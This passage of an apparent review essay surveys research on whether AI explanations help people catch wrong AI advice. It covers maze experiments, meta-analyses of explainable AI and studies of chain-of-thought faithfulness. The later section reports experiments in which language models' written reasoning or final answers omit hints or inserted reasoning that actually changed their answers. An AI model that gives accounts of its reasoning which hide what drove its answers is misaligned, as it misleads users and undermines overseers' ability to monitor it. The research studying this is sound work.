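Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggested that people might have good reasons not to examine explanations, since checking takes effort and following the AI doesn't. If studying an explanation is as much work as solving the problem, many people will do neither and just follow the AI. An explanation should help when it makes checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the problem.

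Researchers used mazes to test whether explanations help people tell right AI advice from wrong, in five experiments with 731 people. Each maze had four exits, only one of them correct. They set a simulated AI to be right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored unaided in pilot tests. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to its chosen exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could see the mistake.

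On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people copied wrong answers. On large mazes, with 50 rows and 50 columns, people who saw the path copied fewer wrong answers. They also got more mazes right, although the researchers had not planned that analysis. The researchers had expected a benefit on the medium mazes too, and suggest that these were not hard enough for the path to save much work.

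The other experiments varied how much effort checking took and how much it was rewarded. Written directions ("left, up, right") described the same path as the highlighting, but people had to match each word to a step on the drawing. People given written directions copied wrong answers more often than those given highlighted paths, and about as often as those given no explanation.

Checking the AI's answer is worth more when the reward is larger. If someone expects the AI to be wrong one time in five, a check that always led to the right exit would raise their chance of success from 80% to 100%. It would therefore be worth a fifth of the reward, which is a fifth of a cent when a maze pays one cent and ten cents when it pays 50. In one experiment, 114 people received both rewards at different stages, and they copied fewer wrong answers when the reward was 50 cents. In the last experiment, 76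 people put a higher money value on explanations that were easier to understand or that came with harder mazes.

In one version, the recommended path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody copied a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version, and each was shown about three wrong answers. The color change also worked more like an alarm than an explanation, and a system that could detect where its path broke the rules would not need to recommend that path.

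### Verification and interpretability

Fok and Daniel Weld turn this idea into a general theory in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). Both had also worked on the experiments of Bansal and colleagues. They argue that an explanation helps a person decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Making a model interpretable or spelling out its reasoning helps only if it makes the answer easier to verify. They also argue that most tasks do not allow easy verification whatever the method of explanation, so explanations can do only limited good.

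The theory fits most of the results so far. Each row of this table compares people who saw the explanation with people who saw the same advice without it.

| Explanation | How a person could use it to check the answer | Effect when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path through a large maze | Trace it and look for a crossed wall | Fewer people followed it |
| Highlighted path through a small maze | The same, but solving the maze is about as quick | No clear change |
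| Written directions through a maze | Match each word to a step on the drawing | No clear change |
| Highlighted words in a beer review | Read the rest of the review as well | Accuracy fell |
| Argument for an answer to a law question | Work through the other answers | Accuracy fell |
| Formula for apartment prices | Ask whether the formula suits this apartment | People corrected it less, unless a message warned them |

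People can verify an answer without being able to interpret the model that produced it. If the highlighted path reaches an exit without crossing a wall, the exit is right, even if the path doesn't reflect how the AI found it. The price formula shows exactly how the model calculates its prediction, but it doesn't prove that an apartment will sell for that price.

A reader can check a mathematical proof or a quotation from a source document without knowing how the model found it. Many important tasks offer nothing similar to check. If a model predicts that a prisoner will reoffend next year, no explanation available today can show that the prediction is right.

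Fok's claim may be too strong if verification means establishing that an answer is right. In the earlier example of the mole and the pen mark, the doctor could not tell from the explanation whether the mole was cancerous, only that the network's answer was poor evidence, which is still useful. A weaker claim, that an explanation must help people detect at least some errors, allows for such cases. But the doctor has to know that pen marks are irrelevant and notice that the network used one. Participants in the apartment experiments had the equivalent information about bathrooms and often failed to use it.

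Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, also want to put verification ahead of post-hoc explanation, but they propose a different kind of verification. Qualified experts would test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify its performance. This could help users decide how much to trust a system overall, but unlike the highlighted path, it could not help them decide case by case.

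### Why explanations can make things worse

People may ignore an explanation because checking it takes effort. But that doesn't explain why people who saw an explanation sometimes did worse on wrong advice than people who saw none. Researchers have suggested that this happens because people take the explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, because it directs their attention to the wrong place, or because it gives them too much to take in.

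In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tested the idea about competence with 200 people. Participants judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, with advice from a model. About half also saw SHAP explanations of how much each feature of the car contributed to the model's advice. The model was originally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it was right only half the time. On average, participants switched from a wrong answer to the model's right one 0.6 times and from a right answer to its wrong one 1.0 times, so the advice left them with about 0.4 fewer correct answers.

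Matschak and colleagues then used questionnaires to look for opposing effects. People who saw explanations rated the AI as more transparent. Those who rated it as more transparent also tended to think it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and people who held either view more strongly tended to abandon more right answers for wrong ones. Among people with similar views of its competence and responsibility, however, those who found it more transparent abandoned fewer right answers. In the researchers' statistical model, the helpful effect was −0.26 and the harmful effects totaled +0.43, for a net harmful effect of +0.17.

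This account of how explanations could both help and harm is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers randomised only whether people saw explanations, not how transparent or competent they thought the AI was. Participants answered the questionnaire after the task, so those who had often followed the AI may have rated it highly to make sense of what they had done. The helpful effect also appears only after the statistical adjustment; without it, people who found the AI more transparent made slightly more harmful switches. In the randomised comparison, the correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful switches was 0.105, too small to distinguish from chance with 200 people.

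Other results limit how much the competence account can explain. If every explanation made an AI look more competent, written directions through the maze should have led people to copy more wrong answers, but they did not. People also didn't follow the two-input price formula more closely than a hidden one on ordinary apartments. They reported more confidence in the two-input formula in the first price experiment, but their estimates didn't reflect this, and the difference in confidence was not significant in the second.

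An explanation can also mislead people by directing their attention. Bansal and colleagues describe a review that starts with a positive sentence and ends negatively. If the explanation highlights only the first sentence, a reader may stop there. In a sample of participants' accounts, 29 people said they had used the explanations to read faster, while only 17 said they had used them to check the model's reasoning. The explanations of wrong answers to the law questions could also mislead, because the researchers wrote each one to persuade readers that the answer was right.

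Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues favour information overload as the explanation for the harm done by the visible formula. In their view, people who were busy with the numbers failed to notice that the apartment was odd, and the warning helped by pointing this out. The third experiment also fits this explanation, since people had already studied each apartment before the formula appeared. But overload should be worse with eight inputs than with two, and the researchers saw no strong effect of the number of inputs on how well people corrected errors, although the eight-input formula did give the worst results on ordinary apartments in the first two experiments. For the unusual apartments, distraction may be a better description than overload, because even two numbers can draw attention away from the bedrooms. The warning is not a decisive test of either idea, since it also told people to take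 the unusual layout into account in their estimates.

### Do some people use explanations better?

If people ignore explanations to save effort, those who enjoy thinking hard might use them better. Psychologists call this trait "need for cognition" and measure it with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems." Vasconcelos and colleagues expected the trait to change the effect of explanations when people worked on the large mazes, but found no clear sign that it did.

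In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) reanalysed two of their earlier experiments, in which 242 people decided on loan or job applications. Everyone saw the AI's recommendation, its confidence and an explanation. For some, the explanation showed how much each feature of the application had contributed, while for others it summarised the model's rules or general behaviour. When the AI was right, the odds of a correct decision were 46% higher for people who saw the feature contributions than for those who saw a summary. This could be because they followed the AI more often, whether or not it was right, so the cases where it was wrong matter more.

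When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, the effect of the explanation depended on the person's need for cognition, or how much they enjoyed thinking. Cau and Spano report that among people with a low need for cognition, about 28% copied the wrong answer when they saw the summary, compared with 11% when they saw the contributions of each feature. Among those with a high need for cognition, 17% copied it with the summary and about 24% with the feature contributions. The more detailed explanation seems to have persuaded more of the people who enjoyed thinking.

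This finding needs replication before anyone designs a system around it. It rests on 133 decisions and was only just statistically significant (p = .041). The percentages also do not match Cau and Spano's table for the hiring task, which implies a fall from about 81% to 62% for the first group and a rise from 67% to 80% for the second. The table has the same pattern but far higher rates. Every group saw some explanation, so the experiments cannot show whether either kind was better than none.

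### What short online tasks cannot show

Nearly all these participants were paid volunteers who did an unfamiliar task online, often for less than 20 minutes. This allows researchers to randomise large groups and control which advice is wrong. It also means participants had little expertise to check an explanation against. Bansal and colleagues mention a readable healthcare model that had learned to predict a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with a history of asthma. Medical experts were suspicious of this, but most online volunteers would have had no reason to question it.

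The stakes were also low. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid participants a flat fee of $1.00 to $2.50, with nothing extra for catching an error. The maze experiments suggest that people check more when a right answer is worth more. A doctor has much stronger reasons than a study participant to check advice but may have less time, so it is unclear whether these experiments exaggerate or understate overreliance at work.

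Experiments with a dozen apartments or 50 reviews also can't show what happens over months of use. People might learn which explanations tend to accompany mistakes, or they might stop reading explanations, which seems more likely when errors are rare. The simulated AI in the maze experiments was wrong in a fifth of cases, and the car-price model in half. If a system is wrong once in 100 cases, even a perfect check improves the user's chance of being right by only one percentage point, so people might not read an explanation that they would use on a maze.

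## What do the pooled studies show?

Experiments on explanations use different tasks, models and participants, so researchers have combined their results in meta-analyses, which average many studies and give more weight to the more precise ones. Meta-analyses usually use standardized effect sizes. A standardized effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 is a difference of five points. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

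On average, people report slightly more trust in AI systems that are more explainable. Explanations add very little to people's accuracy, and a person and an AI working together do worse than the better of the two would do alone.

### Reported trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (0.194 in parts of the paper). They call this moderate in the abstract, but anything from 0.1 to 0.3 is weak on the paper's own scale. With a correlation this size, differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust. The results varied enough between studies to imply a true correlation of about zero in some settings and nearly 0.4 in others.

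The correlation does not establish that explanations cause trust. Sixty of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires. If the same people also rate how explainable a system is, those who like it may rate it highly on both. Trust can also come from something other than explanations. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which people trusted a carbon footprint calculator largely because they believed that researchers, rather than a company, had made it. Detailed explanations of the calculation made little difference.

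Even a strong correlation between explainability and trust would not be clearly desirable, because a good explanation of a bad model should lower trust. Atf and Lewis quote Rudin and her colleagues as saying that interpretable models may also create distrust, because they let users work out whether to trust them. If half the systems in a set of studies deserved more trust than they got and half deserved less, perfect explanations could have an average effect of zero.

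### Task performance

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 27 articles on classification tasks, in which each decision is either right or wrong. People given AI advice with explanations performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people given no help (4,589 participants), but only 0.09 better than people given AI advice without explanations (7,706 participants). With a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, those are gains of 5.2 and 0.9 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice rather than the explanations.

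The benefit of explanations may be smaller still. Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a standard checklist for randomised trials, which covers problems such as unclear assignment to groups, excluding participants after assignment, and selective reporting. In the comparison with unexplained AI, the effect was 0.05 in studies at low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. In the comparison with no help at all, however, the low-risk studies had the larger average.

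After Haag removed five unusual results out of 68, the rest varied little more than chance would predict, and the average effect of explanations barely changed. This suggests that the small average does not come mainly from large gains in some studies cancelling large losses in others. The effect may still depend heavily on the task and the setting, as Haag concludes. Haag also found no significant difference between explanations that showed each input's contribution, those that gave similar examples, and those that described what would have changed the output.

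Within a study, gains when the model is right could still cancel out losses when it is wrong, as some of Bansal and colleagues' results suggest.

An earlier meta-analysis of nine articles, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), found similar effects: 0.59 for explained AI compared with no help, and 0.07 for explained compared with unexplained AI. The second effect was not statistically significant and came from only 999 observations. Some articles appear in both this analysis and Haag's, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

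The two analyses also define "explanation" differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted a display of the model's confidence as an explanation, while Haag put studies that showed a confidence score with no other explanation in the unexplained group. If confidence scores help people, Haag's choice makes explanations look less useful than they would compared with a recommendation alone. But it comes closer to testing whether explanations are worth adding to a system that already displays its confidence, which is the question a designer would ask.

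### Gain over the better partner

An organisation that can use a person, an AI or both needs to know whether the pair outperforms the better of the two working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that reported how well people, the AI and the pair each performed. On average, the pair did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone, with an effect size of 0.23.

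| Analysis | Comparison | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues (2022) | Explained AI against no help | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
| Haag | Explained AI against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Schemmer and colleagues (2022) | Explained AI against unexplained AI | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| Haag | Explained AI against unexplained AI | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Person with AI against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
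| Vaccaro and colleagues | Person with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

When people were better than the AI at the task, adding the AI gave a gain of 0.46 over the people alone, but when the AI was better, adding people gave a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. About two-thirds of the effect sizes came from experiments in which the AI was better, so the overall average loss partly reflects which tasks researchers chose.

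Neither explanations nor displayed confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Compared with the better partner working alone, the average effect was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them. It was −0.12 when people saw the AI's confidence and −0.29 when they did not. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on both and more on how people and AI divide the work.

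That advice goes somewhat further than this evidence supports. Haag compares people who saw an explanation with people who saw advice without one. Vaccaro and colleagues mostly compare experiments that included explanations with different experiments that did not, so differences between the tasks could hide an effect or create one. The gap of 0.17 for displayed confidence is also larger than Haag's effect for explanations. That gap could be due to chance, but the data do not rule out a useful benefit.

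### Did the experiments let people learn?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, argue that these experiments gave people little chance to learn when to rely on the AI. They found that participants were told the right answer after making their decisions in only 10 of the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. Participants typically had a single session with no practice, and the median number of cases was 30.

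Feedback could make explanations more useful by letting people notice which ones tend to accompany mistakes, and the reanalysis fits this idea. In experiments that gave explanations without feedback, the pair did worse than the better partner by 0.31. With both, the pair did better by 0.30, though the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) included zero. Feedback made no clear difference in experiments without explanations.

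None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so the gain may have come from some other difference between the experiments that provided feedback and those that didn't. Bansal and colleagues' experiments on reviews and law questions supplied 36 of the 98 effect sizes with feedback. People and the model did about equally well on those tasks, which makes it easier for a person working with the model to outperform either alone, and explanations did not significantly improve results compared with showing the model's confidence. The largest single source of data on feedback is therefore poor evidence that feedback makes explanations effective.

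The data don't justify the word "crucial" in the reanalysis's title, but its criticism of the earlier experiments is stronger. People who see 30 cases and never learn the answers have little chance to discover where an AI fails, and their results may not predict what happens after a year of use. But many real jobs provide poor feedback too. A doctor may learn only months later, or never, whether a diagnosis was right.

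### Why the three results are compatible

Trust can rise, accuracy can improve slightly, and the pair can still do worse than the better partner, because the results concern different things and use different baselines. Suppose a person is right in a share *h* of cases and an AI in a share *a*. If the person follows the AI in a fraction *q* of their disagreements, regardless of who is right, the expected accuracy is

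h + q(a − h).

When the AI is better, this rises with *q* up to a ceiling of *a*, as in the earlier example of 100 cases.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. People would also have scored 69% if they had followed the AI in about 78% of their disagreements with it, chosen at random.

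Suppose that an explanation makes these people slightly more trusting, so that they follow the AI in 83% of disagreements instead. Their accuracy rises by 0.9 points. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, that is an effect size of 0.09, the same as Haag's average. A questionnaire would show more trust and a performance test would show a small gain, but the pair would still do worse than the AI alone, and the people would be no better at spotting mistakes.

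The same researchers had people classify images of birds with an AI that was again 73% accurate. People scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Following the less accurate AI indiscriminately could only have lowered their score, so they probably had some idea of when it was right. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI, which would explain the split between gains and losses.

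Likewise, the averages could arise because people follow the model's advice more indiscriminately, but other explanations are possible. The meta-analyses pool different sets of studies, so they cannot show whether the people whose trust rose were the ones whose accuracy improved.

Romeo and Conti's (2025) review, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, gives the account some support. It covers 35 studies with 19,774 participants but does not calculate an average effect. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over one's own judgement even when better information contradicts it. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to do nothing because the system gave no alert. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but often do not improve accuracy or reduce the bias. Very technical or overly simple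 explanations may even reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. They recommend explanations that prompt people to check the answer, because studies have linked putting more effort into checking with less complacency.

### Older systems and indirect measures

These averages mostly come from studies of systems much simpler than today's large language models. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and 65 of the 370 effect sizes came from a simulated AI. Atf and Lewis focus on AI that does not generate text or images, and 20 of their 90 studies used decision trees. Haag's analysis covers only classification and mostly post-hoc explanations, so it provides little evidence about inherently interpretable models.

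Newer systems could change the results in either direction. The pair's average effect compared with the better partner working alone rose from −0.56 in experiments published in 2020 to 0.11 in those from 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues see this as a possible sign of progress, perhaps because researchers had begun to design studies in which the pair could do better. In tasks where people wrote or created something, the average gain was 0.19, though this rests on 34 effect sizes and is not statistically significant. But the pair's losses were largest where the AI was the better partner, which will happen more often as models become more capable.

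None of the analyses measures trust calibration directly. A correlation between explainability and trust does not account for how good the system is. Haag acknowledges that accuracy does not capture calibration, and Romeo and Conti excluded studies of trust calibration that did not also address automation bias. Vaccaro and colleagues come closest, because a human-AI pair that outperforms both partners has usually chosen between their answers with some skill. Pairs that fall short may also have some of this skill, but not enough to make up for the good advice they reject.

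A direct test would pool results on whether people accept right advice separately from results on whether they reject wrong advice, but the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed did not all measure these in the same way.

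## Can people rely on a language model's account of its own reasoning?

Many language models now write a chain of thought, which is step-by-step text that comes before the answer or with it. Developers train some models, called reasoning models, to write long chains of thought. This text is easier to follow than the calculations inside a large network, but it is output, like the answer, and nothing guarantees that it describes those calculations faithfully. Even a faithful account might not help a reader judge whether the answer is right.

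It also matters whether a user sees the full chain of thought (the reasoning trace), a summary of it, or an explanation that the model writes once the answer is fixed. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users summaries rather than the actual traces.

### Planting a hint

Suppose a model answers C to an exam question. A researcher asks again, adding the sentence "A professor thinks the answer is B", and the model answers B. The researcher checks whether the chain of thought mentions the professor. Repeating this over many questions gives a disclosure rate. If the hint changed 200 answers and the chain of thought mentioned it in 60 of those cases, the rate is 30%.

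*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) reported an early version of this test. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024), Turpin and colleagues introduced biases into the input and found that models could write plausible explanations that did not mention the bias.

The test works because the researcher knows one real cause of the answer and can look for it in the model's account. It doesn't show whether the model reports causes that nobody planted. Models also sometimes change their answers between runs, so a few of the changes may be unrelated to the hint.

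### Altering the reasoning

The other main test changes the chain of thought and checks whether the answer changes too. If it doesn't, the model had probably settled on its answer regardless of the text. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with a model of 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They altered the text in four ways:

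- they cut it off after each sentence and asked for an answer;
- they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there;
- they reworded the beginning and let the model continue;
- they replaced all of it with dots.

In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures in its written reasoning and chose the correct option, 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in that reasoning, the model continued from the altered text and got 6%, which was not among the options, then chose 4.67%. Its answer clearly depended on the written reasoning.

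How much the chain of thought affected the model's final answer varied by task. It changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. The model got 96% of the easiest science questions right with or without a chain of thought, while on the algebra problems the chain of thought raised its accuracy from 28% to 43%. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model may depend more on its written reasoning when it can't do the task otherwise. The pattern isn't perfect, because the chain of thought had its second-largest influence on a set of logic questions, where it improved accuracy by only one percentage point.

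The other two changes tested whether the text helps for a reason other than its content. Replacing the text with dots gave the model as much room for extra computation but did not improve its answers. Rewording it left performance about the same, which is evidence against the idea that the model was storing information in its choice of words.

Each of these tests can rule out only one way of being unfaithful. If changing the text changes the answer, the text affects the answer, but something it leaves out may affect it too. Text that has no effect on the answer isn't necessarily false. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the conclusion was inevitable could still correctly describe how the model reached it.

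### Does faithfulness fall as models grow?

Lanham and colleagues also compared models ranging from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. They used a simpler measure, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. A high share counts as unfaithful because the model apparently didn't need the written reasoning. By this measure, faithfulness rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell. They concluded that larger and more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks they studied. If so, a hospital that chose a more capable model would often get less reliable explanations.

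Bentham and colleagues repeated the comparison on three other model families. In Llama 2, which has models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the larger models again scored as less faithful. In a family of much smaller models, the turning point came at 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion. The third family showed no particular trend on its own.

Bentham and colleagues then questioned this measure. Weak models often pick the same letter whatever the question, so they give the same answer with and without a chain of thought even if reasoning plays no part. To correct for this, the researchers divided each model's score by how often it picks the same letter after the options are shuffled. Suppose a weak and a strong model both give the same answer with and without a chain of thought on 80% of questions. If the weak model also picks the same letter 80% of the time after shuffling, its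 corrected score is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1. If the strong model does so 25% of the time, its corrected score is 0.8 / 0.25 = 3.2, which makes it look much less faithful.

Across models and tasks, the corrected scores closely followed accuracy, which accounted for 74% of their variation. This may be because a model that gets 96% of questions right both with and without a chain of thought must give the same answer on at least 92% of them. The measure would rate that model unfaithful even if its text described the calculation accurately. It therefore can't distinguish a model whose text hides its reasons from one for which the questions are easy.

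Other researchers have argued that larger models are generally more faithful. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) attributes such contradictions to differences in the models and evaluation methods. For now, a model's size is a poor guide to whether its written reasoning is faithful.

### Newer reasoning models

Training models to reason at length seems to have helped. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned the cues that influenced them significantly more often than other models did, across different types of cue. But reasoning models still leave cues out. Palod and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, as evidence that models are not always faithful to their reasoning traces.

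How often a model acknowledges using a hint can depend heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. Someone who tested it only with harmful hints would therefore greatly overestimate how often it acknowledges hints in general.

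What users can learn about a model's reasoning also depends on whether they read its reasoning trace or only its final answer. *Lie to Me* reports that GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, acknowledged the hint in 93% of its reasoning traces but in none of its final answers. These figures are approximate because they come from keyword searches, which can miss an acknowledgement or count an irrelevant mention. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) similarly found that, depending on the type of hint, between 38.7% and 72.2% of cases had an acknowledgement in the trace but not in the answer.

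*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) combined the two tests by inserting a sentence into the trace itself, such as "I should avoid Lincoln". In DeepSeek-R1, the share of answers that included the item to be avoided fell from 99.7% to 26.4% when the inserted reasoning was extreme, and to 43.6% when it was plausible. When explaining its answers, the model disclosed the inserted reasoning only 5.1% of the time in the extreme case and 35.3% in the plausible one. The trace can therefore change the answer, as a faithful trace should, but the model's later account often omits that influence.

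All the models in these 2026 results have public weights, so anyone can read and edit their traces. Outsiders cannot do this with a commercial model if its developer shows them only summaries.

### What partly faithful reasoning is good for

A chain of thought that sometimes omits a cause can still be informative when it mentions one. Suppose a hint influenced 200 of a model's 1,000 answers, and the chain of thought mentions the hint in 40% of those 200 cases and in no others. A mention then proves that the hint influenced the answer. The other 920 chains of thought don't mention the hint, but it still influenced 120 of those answers, or 13%. Finding no mention therefore lowers the probability that the hint influenced an answer from 20% to 13%, which is only slightly reassuring.

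A developer who checks all 1,000 traces finds 80 real cases and can look for what they have in common, but a user with a single answer learns very little if its trace mentions no hint.

Written reasoning is probably most useful for checking a model's answer when the model couldn't do the task without it. Lanham and colleagues' results suggest that a model that needs several steps to solve an algebra problem often relies on the steps it has written, so a mistake in them is a good reason to doubt the answer. On easy questions the text has less influence on the answer, so a mistake in it is weaker evidence that the answer is wrong.

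Readers who have the skill and take the trouble can also check a step without knowing whether it is faithful, as with the highlighted paths in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes.

### Longer explanations and cited sources

Many users can't check the steps in a model's explanation, so they may treat it mainly as a sign of competence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) compared users' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. According to Palod and colleagues, users who saw the model's default explanations overestimated its accuracy. Koch's *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports that the experiments had 301 participants and that longer explanations made them more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

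A language model can write four detailed paragraphs about an answer whether the answer is right or wrong. Readers may still be tempted to judge the answer by the length of the explanation, because length often reflects knowledge when a person is writing. Someone who can write four detailed paragraphs about a drug usually knows more about it than someone who can write only one sentence.

In a 2025 experiment on general knowledge questions, Kim and colleagues separated the effect of explanations from that of two things a reader can check, sources and inconsistencies in the text. According to Palod and colleagues' summary of the results, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong answers.

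People can be impressed by a citation without opening the source. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can increase trust even when they give the answer little support.

### Showing people the full trace

Palod and colleagues tested whether reasoning traces help people who can't solve the problem themselves. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave each of them eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Four of the answers were right and four wrong. Participants saw the answer alone or with one of four kinds of text, and said whether they thought it was correct. Each correct judgement earned them 25 cents.

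| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Explanation in favour of the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative, and that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The one-sided explanation did lead people to accept more right answers and more wrong ones. But people who saw the full trace accepted far more right answers and no more wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone, and they distinguished right answers from wrong ones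 about as well as people who saw the two-sided explanation.

The experiment is also too small to show which text is best. With 25 people in each group, each percentage is based on about 100 judgements. Chance alone could easily produce the seven-point gap in wrong answers between the two-sided version and no text. The two-sided version is promising because it was the only one that clearly improved both figures, but the test needs repeating with more people.

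A larger experiment, reported in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), gives a stronger reason for caution. In it, 752 people acted as hiring managers. For the first 20 candidates, the participant and the AI saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, the participant also saw a personality rating, which counted for more than either of the others. The researchers told participants that the AI did not have this rating. Each person decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again. Some also saw a brief or longer version of the AI's reasoning.

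People overruled the AI more often once they knew something important that it did not, as they should have, but those who saw its reasoning did so less than those who did not. In the second half, 77.3% of final decisions agreed with the AI when people saw no reasoning, compared with 81.3% when they saw the brief version and 81.7% when they saw the longer one. The extra rating raised accuracy by 18.2 points without reasoning, 16.2 points with the brief version and 15.0 points with the longer one.

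Some of that difference may have a harmless cause. Chen and colleagues report that seeing the reasoning slightly improved people's accuracy in the first half, when they had no extra information, which left them less room to improve later. The rise in agreement is harder to explain as harmless, because the AI's reasoning covered only education and experience and so gave people no reason to discount what they knew about personality. The longer version was no more persuasive than the brief one in this experiment, unlike in those of Steyvers and colleagues. People saw a tidied rewrite of the reasoning rather than the raw trace. The rewrite is closer to what commercial products show but may be easier to believe.

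### Explanations that cite the question

Experts who compete at a task they know well may read explanations more critically. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams and picked AI teammates from 16 systems. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, saw the answers, confidence and explanations of two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer.

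The teams were right 42.8% of the time on their own, and a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time. Together they reached 81.7%, more than the 77.6% they would have scored by always picking the better of the two AI answers. This is a clear case of complementary performance, which the organisers encouraged by choosing questions on which people and AI had different weaknesses.

Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. In one round, one AI teammate agreed with the players' answer with 95% confidence, while the other gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players read both explanations, preferred the one that cited the text of the question, and switched to that teammate's answer, which was right. Players can easily check such a citation because they have the question in front of them.

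This was an observational study, and Gor and colleagues say it can't establish cause. Systems that cite clues may be better systems, or may cite them mainly on easier questions. One of the researchers also watched recordings of the games and judged that explanations decided only 4.4% of the teams' revisions, while agreement between the two AI teammates decided 54.8% and the players' own knowledge 35.0%.

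Gor and colleagues also examined which features of an explanation were associated with a correct answer and which with players' choices. Another language model rated how well each explanation showed an understanding of the question, and these ratings predicted correctness 76% of the time. The best predictor of players' choices was whether the explanation contained quotation marks, at 70%, followed by how closely its wording resembled the question. Citing evidence was the only feature among the strongest predictors of both. Even experts seem to have responded partly to how an explanation looked.

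The teams also gave too much weight to agreement. When one AI teammate repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the teams failed to switch in 64.5% of 31 cases. But they improved with practice. When the AI teammates disagreed, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% later. This fits Berger and colleagues' argument that people need a chance to learn when to rely on an AI.

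### Persuasive and unfaithful

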